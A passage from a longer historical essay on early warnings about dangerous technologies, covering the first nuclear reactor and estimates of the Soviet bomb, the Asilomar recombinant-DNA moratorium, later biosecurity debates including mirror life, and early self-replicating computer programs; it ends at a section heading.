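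On 2 December Fermi had George Weil pull out the last control rod in steps. After each step Fermi predicted where the trace on the recorder would level off, and he was right each time. Shortly before lunch a safety rod slammed in, a false alarm caused by a trigger set too low. In mid-afternoon the trace kept climbing instead of leveling off. The group stopped the pile at about half a watt, after 28 minutes according to the Department of Energy, or less than five according to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016). Ten days later they ran it at 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation in and around the building.

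### What the pile announced

The first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, 31 months after the pile first ran. That bomb and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium, which forms when the common kind of uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor like the pile. Separating plutonium from uranium chemically is far easier than separating two kinds of uranium from each other.

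The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and needed no reactor, so the pile was, strictly, a precursor of only one of the two kinds of bomb. Ord notes that the United States pursued both in parallel and finished the first of each within three days of the other. An observer who watched only for reactors could have missed the work on the uranium bomb.

Hardly anyone could observe it; the Department of Energy lists 43 people who were present. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, telephoned James Conant, one of the project's leaders, and told him in an improvised code that the Italian navigator had landed in the New World. Szilard shook Fermi's hand and said the day would go down as a black one in human history. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the mistaken beliefs behind past arms races, includes Szilard's remark in its chronology of the project.

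The pile can look like the event that made the United States decide to produce plutonium, but the dates don't fit:

- In June 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Big Science* (2014), Roosevelt approved a plan for the Army to produce a bomb before the end of the war.
- On 18 November General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, appointed engineers under Warren Lewis to review the competing methods. A history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that later separated uranium, says they drafted their report, which recommended full-sized piles, before returning to Chicago to see the experiment.
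- On 1 December Groves authorised the chemical company du Pont to design and build the plutonium plant.
- On 2 December the pile ran, with a du Pont engineer from the review committee watching.
- On 10 December the Military Policy Committee (1942), which supervised the project, decided to carry the Chicago method forward "full blast".
- On 28 December Roosevelt approved the whole programme.

The pile mostly confirmed decisions already made. In the days after it ran, the project's leaders argued mainly about a different method, separating uranium isotopes with magnets. The experiment still mattered because they had only $85 million of an estimated $400 million and could have changed course. If the pile had failed, they might have delayed or dropped plutonium. They would probably have continued with uranium-235, since the Lewis committee gave a uranium method the best overall chance of success.

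Two weeks after the experiment, Bush (1942) reported to the vice-president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*. He put the pile seventh in a list of eight items of progress and elsewhere got its date wrong by a day. He gave bomb production an extremely small chance of starting before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945 and a good chance by the middle of 1945. This forecast was close, as the July 1945 test came about two weeks after the last of those dates.

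The project eventually cost about $2 billion, roughly five times his estimate. The extra spending probably helped the project meet his forecast date. Ord attributes the near-simultaneous completion of the two bombs to a strict timetable and a willingness to spend whatever it took to meet it.

Bush also concluded from the pile that any reactor that generated power would make plutonium as a by-product, so a country with nuclear power stations would also have material that was probably an explosive. He warned that this raised questions about control and post-war relations "of the greatest gravity". He was right years in advance, but secrecy kept his warning from nearly everyone who would later have to deal with the problem.

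### A race with one runner

Bush also reported that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. The evidence was that German work had begun in 1939 and that a plant in occupied Norway had increased its output of heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Bush admitted that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation", but he thought American energy could overcome the handicap if the race was long enough. He therefore welcomed any technical obstacle that both sides faced.

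Germany had given up on a bomb six months before the pile ran. *Are you really in a race?* dates the decision to June 1942 and says that German leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the labour and materials elsewhere. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that when the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project employed about a thousand people.

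Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies through Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Fear of a German bomb had started the American project, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left around that time because that reason was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the work did not slow down, because it no longer depended much on the false alarm that had started it.

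*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists who pressed for a bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. This is possible but hard to establish. It assumes that the United States would not have made the effort without them, but Wellerstein doubts that the letter to Roosevelt changed the timing much, and Britain independently decided in 1941 to build a bomb. The essay seems right on its narrower point that knowing whether the other side was racing would have been extremely valuable.

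### What Moscow noticed

The silence of the American journals, which revealed the project to Soviet physicists, lasted until 1946, when *Physical Review* published the papers it had withheld (APS News, 2024). Some accounts say the Soviet physicists noticed the silence in 1940, but Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography of the physicist Georgy Flerov, gives the date as 1942, when Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He saw that nuclear articles had vanished from the latest foreign journals, concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin.

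The Soviet scientist Igor Golovin gave a third version, which the bookseller Ptak quotes from the physicist Herbert York. Golovin recalled that American physicists had published no response to a Soviet discovery, Flerov's finding that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. The stories may all be true, since papers on fission disappeared from the journals gradually and different readers could have noticed at different times.

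The British MAUD report gave Stalin's government much better evidence than missing articles did. But Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow when it arrived, so nobody acted on it. Holloway says that Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 after reports of German work. When the project's scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, read the MAUD report that autumn, he saw that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

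Even so, in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people. Stalin turned the project into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000. The bombing did more to expand the project than four years of accurate intelligence had, although the end of the war in Europe also freed people and money.

### The scientists' appeals

In the spring of 1945 the scientists in Chicago began trying to influence what the government would do with the bomb. Szilard took a memorandum about the coming danger to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state. By Szilard's later account, Byrnes answered that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia.

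On 11 June a committee of seven Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck completed the Franck Report. They argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from other countries. They also thought other nations might need three or four years to catch up with the United States. A few days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, told the government they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

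Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed. They asked him to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and to make the decision personally. They warned that once rival powers had such weapons, American cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The final version is dated 17 July, the day after the test and twenty days before Hiroshima, but Truman apparently never saw it.

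These scientists had 31 months' notice of the bomb from the pile, and they made their formal appeals in the last two. They had some excuse, since Germany did not surrender until May. Secrecy also prevented them from going to Congress or the public, so their warnings had to go through the officials running the project, who by then had planned for years to use the bomb as soon as it was ready.

### Dating the Soviet bomb

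The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had been trying to predict the date for almost three years. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the estimates:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | doubtful before 1953 |
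| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

None of the intelligence estimates allowed for a Soviet bomb in 1949, and the last appeared five days before the test. Steury remarks that the estimates became more precise and less accurate. The Franck committee had made a more accurate forecast in 1945, although it had no intelligence service and there was no Soviet programme of any size to observe.

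The June 1947 estimate came closest, and it measured Soviet progress against the Chicago pile. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small experimental reactor, like the American one of December 1942. They then assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union would get from there to a bomb in 31 months, as the United States had. Counting from June 1947, that gave January 1950.

The American interval from first pile to first bomb test closely matched the Soviet one, although Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The first Soviet pile went critical in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later, about three weeks longer than the Americans had taken. If the analysts had known when the pile started, adding the American interval to that date would have given them early August 1949. The match may be partly luck, since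 there are only two cases and Soviet scientists had spies' reports and knew that a bomb could work. But the analysts' main mistake in that estimate was about the starting point, because they didn't know that the precursor, a working pile, had already appeared.

Western analysts failed to foresee when the Soviet Union would have a bomb because they based their estimates on its uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the country had little, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore elsewhere. This approach was sensible in 1945, when, according to Holloway, even Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the part of Germany they occupied.

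Some evidence indicated that the surveys were misleading. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can be used to make uranium metal. The United States produced three to five tons a year. The shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the surveys allowed for, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's figures. The analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large reactors but decided that the Soviet Union could not have the uranium to run them. Steury suggests that many of them, as scientists, trusted hard geological data over spies' reports. He also notes that none of the about 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

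A year later, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) partly corrected the mistake. It told Truman that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low, and it raised the number of bombs the Soviet Union might have by 1955. But it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb, even though the supposed uranium shortage had been a main reason for expecting it so late.

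After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) noted that American intelligence had been right about the type of bomb, which was probably plutonium. The United States had also detected the explosion, which the Soviet government had not announced. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, writes that some officials had wanted a way to detect tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". A provisional monitoring network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, when analysts still thought a test was years away.

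## Recombinant DNA and its successors, 1971–2026

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked their colleagues to stop doing certain experiments, much as Szilard had asked physicists to stop publishing. Nobody had been hurt, but the biologists had learned to make *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and they feared turning a harmless laboratory microbe into a dangerous one. Time's *DOOMSDAY* noted that scientists had not tried to police themselves in this way since 1939. The pause became a well-known model for handling risky research, but the danger turned out to be very small. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was starting to use the same methods in a secret weapons programme.

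### Berg's postponed experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry new genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the hybrid DNA would copy itself inside *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. That June she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

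Accounts differ on how far Berg meant to go. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he had not planned to put the hybrid into bacteria, whereas Fredrickson says he postponed this step. Berg spent the summer asking other scientists what they thought. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily arguing until midnight over the hazards of genetic engineering. By autumn Berg had decided to wait. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that he had wanted to be sure there was no risk, a much stricter standard than he later proposed for everyone else.

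The virus SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine given to several million people. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no sign that cancer had become more common among the vaccinated people, but agreed that the question needed more thorough study. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had been pressing for precautions, told Fredrickson that he left the meeting less worried.

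They also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the dead might include people who had no part in the research and would get no credit for it. Two years later, however, Watson was the best-known opponent of restrictions.

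### The call for a moratorium

In 1972 researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that made it much easier to join pieces of DNA. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford then combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and got the combination to work in *E. coli*. By one account, Cohen made Boyer promise not to mention this at the June 1973 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist meeting. Boyer did anyway, and somebody called out that they could now combine any DNA.

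Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards, and got about half an hour on the last morning. The scientists still present voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and agreed to publish the request.

This was the first warning most biologists had. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a companion to her study of Szilard, Grace (2015) found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technique years ahead, as Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons. David Baltimore, who helped to organise the conference, told her he knew of nobody who had predicted it and would probably have heard if someone had.

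The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. In the resulting letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work:

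- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have them;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses.

They also asked scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their recommendations would hold back worthwhile experiments.

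| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1971 | Pollack objects to Berg's plan | – |
| June 1973 | Gordon Conference votes to raise the alarm | 2 years |
| 26 July 1974 | *Science* prints the call for a moratorium | 13 months |
| 24–27 February 1975 | Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | 7 months |
| July 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | 16 months |
| End of 1978 | First substantial relaxation | about 2½ years |

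The letter came thirteen months after the Gordon Conference, which was quick for a scientific community with no procedure for handling such concerns, but too slow to stop the first experiments. In that time, several groups made new bacterial DNA with antibiotic resistance, put toad genes into *E. coli*, and prepared to do the same with fruit-fly DNA. If any of this work had been dangerous, the letter would have come too late.

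According to the National Library of Medicine, every scientist observed the moratorium. Several things probably helped it succeed where Szilard's pact had failed. The letter came from leaders of the field, and the Academy backed it. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to lose, signed it. Grace adds that the committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The letter also promised a meeting within months, so nobody was giving up the work indefinitely.

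### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975, with 16 journalists watching. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later pointed out that no one could find out how large the risk was without experimenting, and so taking at least a small risk. The moratorium covered some of the experiments that could have measured the risk.

They had some evidence. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, reported that K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. One researcher said he had swallowed his engineered bacteria and felt fine, but this test could not have revealed a rare hazard. A working group had also written a long analysis of how likely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it.

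On the second day Watson called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. Hardly any new evidence had appeared. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports Watson's complaint that the risks could not even be measured. The organisers wanted rules because the risks were unknown, whereas Watson thought this ignorance gave no grounds for them. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, broke the deadlock for many people by asking whether anyone present believed the work could be done with absolutely no hazard.

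The participants were also judging their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were doubtful. Pollack told Grace's sources that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own research. Universities also stood to make money. Cobb says that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California in San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. If the participants had known, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves might have looked like a way of protecting a business.

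On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the audience by explaining what could happen to scientists and universities if someone got hurt. The organisers stayed up all night writing a statement, and the next morning a large majority voted for it. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen. The following day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

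### Matching containment to estimated risk

The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, replaced the choice between doing an experiment and banning it with a scale. The stricter the containment, the riskier the work it could cover:

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
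| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and expected to be minimal | Normal practice in a clinical laboratory |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but probably no more harmful than the old | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something harmful to health or the environment | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, weakened bacteria |
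| High | Severe harm possible | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

A group of experiments above these levels, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, was not to be done yet. Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive. They wanted strict standards at the start and expected to revise them up or down as people learned more.

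The main new idea was *biological containment*, which Brenner promoted. It meant working with weakened microbes that could not live outside the laboratory, so that safety would depend less on people never making mistakes. The NIH guidelines of July 1976 graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. At that rate, about ten would survive a spill of a billion. If good laboratory practice reduced the spill to a million, there would be an average of one survivor per hundred such spills. The effects of the two kinds of containment multiply as long as they fail independently.

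The calculation depends on the survival figure, and Grace reports that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers thought. She also points out that the value of containment depends on what escapes. Suppose a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if one escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month.

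### What the risk assessments found

The guidelines did not calm the public. Citizens and some scientists campaigned against the research in university towns, and the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned it. Members of Congress proposed several bills, but none passed. Meanwhile, biologists began to collect the evidence they had lacked at Asilomar.

In 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. The same year biologists discovered that animal genes are usually split by stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium carrying an animal gene would often be unable to use it. Two of the discoverers, Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, had attended the Asilomar meeting before anyone knew this.

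In the most direct test, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH used a maximum-containment laboratory to check whether mice could catch a mouse tumour virus from bacteria carrying its DNA. This was close to what Pollack had feared for people and SV40. The team reported its results in 1979, almost five years after the letter that had asked for such experiments. Mice fed the bacteria did not become infected, and putting the viral DNA into bacteria made it far less infectious than the virus itself. The test covered only one virus in one animal, so it could not rule out every hazard, but it made the original scenario look remote.

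The NIH made its first substantial changes to the rules at the end of 1978 and kept relaxing them as evidence came in. By 2015, according to Grace, they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar '75* (2008), a biologist's blog post on Berg's essay, says that many scientists' fears proved unfounded.

### A false alarm or a cheap precaution

By the definition used here, the warning about accidents was a false alarm. Critics can point out that for almost four years researchers had to do some routine experiments in special laboratories that few universities had. The rules were especially strict for mammalian DNA because it might contain hidden viruses. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations with the public. Some critics also think scientists should have known better in 1975. The Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis, for instance, argued from natural selection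 that an engineered microbe would usually be at a disadvantage in the wild.

Supporters answer that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. In their view, even a small chance of an epidemic was worth a seven-month delay. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging the precautions fairly must ignore both the later safety record and the medicines and discoveries the research produced. The precautions had some benefits even without the danger. Many of the new molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and some still sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Berg and the geneticist George Church consider better laboratory safety one of Asilomar's most important results.

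The moratorium seems to have been worthwhile. It was short and covered few experiments. It gained time and goodwill, and got people to agree on rules before a mistake or a law forced them to. The years afterwards are harder to defend, because much of the decisive evidence came only later, from specialists in infectious disease and from experiments that the organisers could have started sooner. Berg and colleagues had written that molecular biologists did not usually do such research and would need help from people who did.

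It remains unclear whether the same people would have stopped if the danger had been real. A large part of the field would have had to give up its most promising work because of an uncertain argument, and scientists did not have to make that choice at Asilomar. Grace notes that they managed to prohibit a few experiments, but that many wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them and some believed that nobody should ever constrain science.

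### The programme nobody discussed

The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore later said that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may well be right, since 150 biologists were unlikely to settle military policy in four days. One working group did warn of military uses and recommended a treaty against them. Governments had already negotiated one, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's provisions for checking compliance.

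The Soviet government had already decided to cheat. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, around the time the United States gave up its own biological weapons. From about 1972, Soviet scientists tried to use genetic engineering to produce microbes that would make better weapons than natural ones. One aim was bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, which was very close to the first item on the list of experiments that Berg's committee asked the world in 1974 to put off.

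Soviet biology was backward at the time, and Zilinskas says that scientists "played the military card" to get support for genetics. In 1971 four of them sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum offering military advances. One of the four was Aleksandr Baev. Fredrickson lists him, as A. A. Bayev, among the five Soviet participants at Asilomar. Cobb says that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the weapons programme. At the end of the conference, a Soviet spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

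Western governments had one strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological institute. American officials suspected an accident at the institute and protested repeatedly. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The officials were right, but the outbreak revealed little about the size of the programme or its use of genetic engineering.

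That information came from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. The American and British governments protested privately in May 1990. A second senior official, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, the same year that President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the treaty. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme had nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants, as well as five military facilities. Zilinskas writes in another paper that many outside the security world learned of the programme only in 1994, when a British newspaper told Pasechnik's story.

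Western governments missed the Soviet genetic work for about 17 years, from its start until the first defection. They were lucky that the weapons the Soviet Union stockpiled contained no genetically modified microbes, although it had tested some and had them ready by about 1990. Baltimore told Grace decades later that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones. He also thought that worry about recombinant DNA had probably drawn attention away from natural germs.

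No rules the biologists could have written at Asilomar would have stopped the Soviet programme. Their rules protected people against careless scientists and assumed that nobody wanted a dangerous organism. Openness made the moratorium work, but everyone took the absence of visible violations as evidence that all were complying. Scientists who published their results probably were, but violations in secret laboratories would not have been visible.

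### Mousepox and bird flu

In January 2001 Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had altered had unexpectedly killed mice, including some vaccinated against mousepox. They had been working on a contraceptive vaccine for mice. The virus doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and many readers took the result as a warning that someone might defeat a human vaccine in a similar way. The researchers had debated whether to publish and decided that people ought to know.

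Two other Australian virologists soon argued that earlier published work had made the result predictable. If so, a usable warning sign existed before the experiment, and even specialists had missed it, much as physicists had missed fission. In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies, led by the biologist Gerald Fink, recommended reviewing certain kinds of experiment for possible misuse. The next year the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had only advisory powers.

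The board faced its hardest case in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The researchers said the work showed that a pandemic was possible and would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared an accident, or that publication would help someone make the virus to cause harm.

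In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and in March the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

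The flu researchers' pause resembled the one in 1974, but it came after the disputed experiments, whereas Berg's committee had asked scientists to stop before they did the experiments on its list. For the flu work, the only decision left was who could read the results, and no decision about publication could have prevented an accident during the experiments. The American government later paused funding for some research of this kind, from 2014 to 2017, and then began to review proposals before funding them, early enough to affect whether a virus was made.

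### Mirror life

The warning about *mirror life* came much earlier in the technology's development. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody had made one when 38 scientists warned about the idea in *Science* in December 2024. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that few natural enemies could keep it in check. They thought making one would take at least ten years and a great deal of money. They said scientists should not try to make one, and funders should not pay for the work, unless strong evidence of safety appeared.

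Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. She told Michigan Public (2025) that the hazards discussed at Asilomar in 1975 came from combining properties of existing organisms, whereas with mirror life biologists might build from scratch something that does not exist in nature.

She was attending a meeting held at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. This time 300 people came from six continents, and the programme included biological weapons, as well as mirror life and the use of AI in biotechnology. Cobb, who took part, says the organisers soon gave up on agreeing a position even for each theme. Instead they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of the participants. One group rejected the idea that mirror life is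 inevitable. An entreaty can show that some experts are worried, but it binds nobody, and because it needed only 10% support, it is weak evidence of what the other participants thought.

At further meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, participants discussed which research to restrict. Few people want to ban mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But better mirror molecules, and especially the machinery for making them, are also steps towards a mirror cell. A rule that applies only to the finished bacterium might come too late, while restricting the first steps would stop harmless research.

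Mirror life also raises Kourilsky's problem in a harder form. The NIH could test the fear about tumour viruses by feeding bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory. Testing a mirror bacterium directly would require making one, which the authors want nobody to do. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but they would still have to guess how a whole organism would behave. If nobody makes one, the warning may never be proved right or wrong.

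The ten-year estimate is a guess about a technology that nobody has built, and the scientists had no earlier case to compare it with. If it is right, there is far more time than biologists had in 1973, when their first warning was a result that had already been obtained. The warning also comes before companies have much to lose. Cobb thinks this is when people should decide whether to develop a technology, because there is little anyone can do once large financial interests are involved.

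## Self-replicating programs from Creeper to NotPetya, 1971–2017

Unlike mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, self-replicating programs had existed for about seventeen years when one disrupted the Internet in November 1988. Programmers first used self-replication, which testers now look for in AI agents, as a convenient way to share work between computers. A *worm* is a program that runs on its own and copies itself to other machines, while a *virus* is code that attaches itself to other programs.

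### Creeper and the Xerox worm

Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper in 1971 for the Arpanet, the American military-funded network that grew into the Internet. Creeper demonstrated his work on letting programs move to whichever computer was least busy or already held the data they needed. It printed a short message on one machine and moved to the next, deleting itself as it left. Popular histories call it the first computer virus, and some give it an exact date. *50 years of malware?* (Kopriva, 2021) reviews the few trustworthy accounts and finds that the exact date is unknown, that the operators of the machines had agreed to the test, and that Creeper did no harm.

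Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of just moving. In *Q&A with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper “Virus”*, he told the blogger js that Creeper could have reached at most 28 machines. He realized that a bug might make such a program copy itself forever, so he wrote Reaper, which went from machine to machine shutting down any Creeper it found. Later in the interview he gave a different motive, the satisfaction of having done it. He had this remedy while the network was still small enough for one program to check every machine.

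At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, John Shoch and Jon Hupp wanted to use the hundred or so office computers that sat idle at night. Their worm spread a computation over several idle machines and replaced any that dropped out. One version displayed a cartoon of the day around the building, and another telephoned people to wake them. They circulated a first account, *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, in May 1980, and followed it with a fuller one, *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982).

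One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed. When anyone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again, and some of the machines that might still be running the worm were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy of the program had been damaged as it moved. They could stop it only because a vague worry about something like this had led them to build in an emergency signal that made every copy quit. The signal worked, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

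Afterwards they wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could automatically shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. Their later worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

Shoch and Hupp took the name "worm" from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program without destroying the whole network. They considered such a program well beyond what anyone could then build. But their own small experiment had accidentally taken over the computers in a building, and they admitted that they did not fully understand why some worms grew out of control. They treated this as an engineering problem and solved it for their own network. Their account gave everyone else an early warning, about eight and a half years before a similar incident on the Internet.

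### Cohen's virus

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of writing a virus to demonstrate at a weekly security seminar. His adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name "virus". According to WeLiveSecurity (2017), neither of them knew about Creeper or the other early programs, so they could not draw on the earlier programmers' experience.

Cohen wrote the virus in eight hours. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes five trials he ran, with permission, on a shared computer. Each time, the virus gave him complete control of the system in less than an hour, and once in under five minutes. It spread even to users who knew about the trial. Cohen had expected the virus to work but was surprised by how quickly it did.

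The administrators then banned all further security experiments on their system, including some that might have improved its protection. Cohen negotiated for months to run trials on other kinds of computer elsewhere, but was refused. He says the security officer would not read his proposals. Cohen called this a fear reaction and argued that a ban stops only the people who obey it.

He was not a neutral witness, and administrators responsible for other people's files had some reason to refuse a program that could take over the machine in minutes. But they also refused to let him study old activity records with the private details removed, which is harder to defend because reading those records could not have infected anything.

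Some administrators did cooperate, and in August 1984 Cohen began measuring how people shared programs on two systems. A few users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting them would slow a virus greatly. The main administrator was surprised by who some of these users were. Cohen had little data, but he concluded that viruses could spread through networks as they did within one computer. He called them a "widespread and fairly immediate threat".

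Three years after the paper, he asked the US National Science Foundation for money to study countermeasures. By his account in *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003), the agency turned him down because the subject was not "of current interest". The Internet's first major worm appeared about a year later.

### Why no detector is perfect

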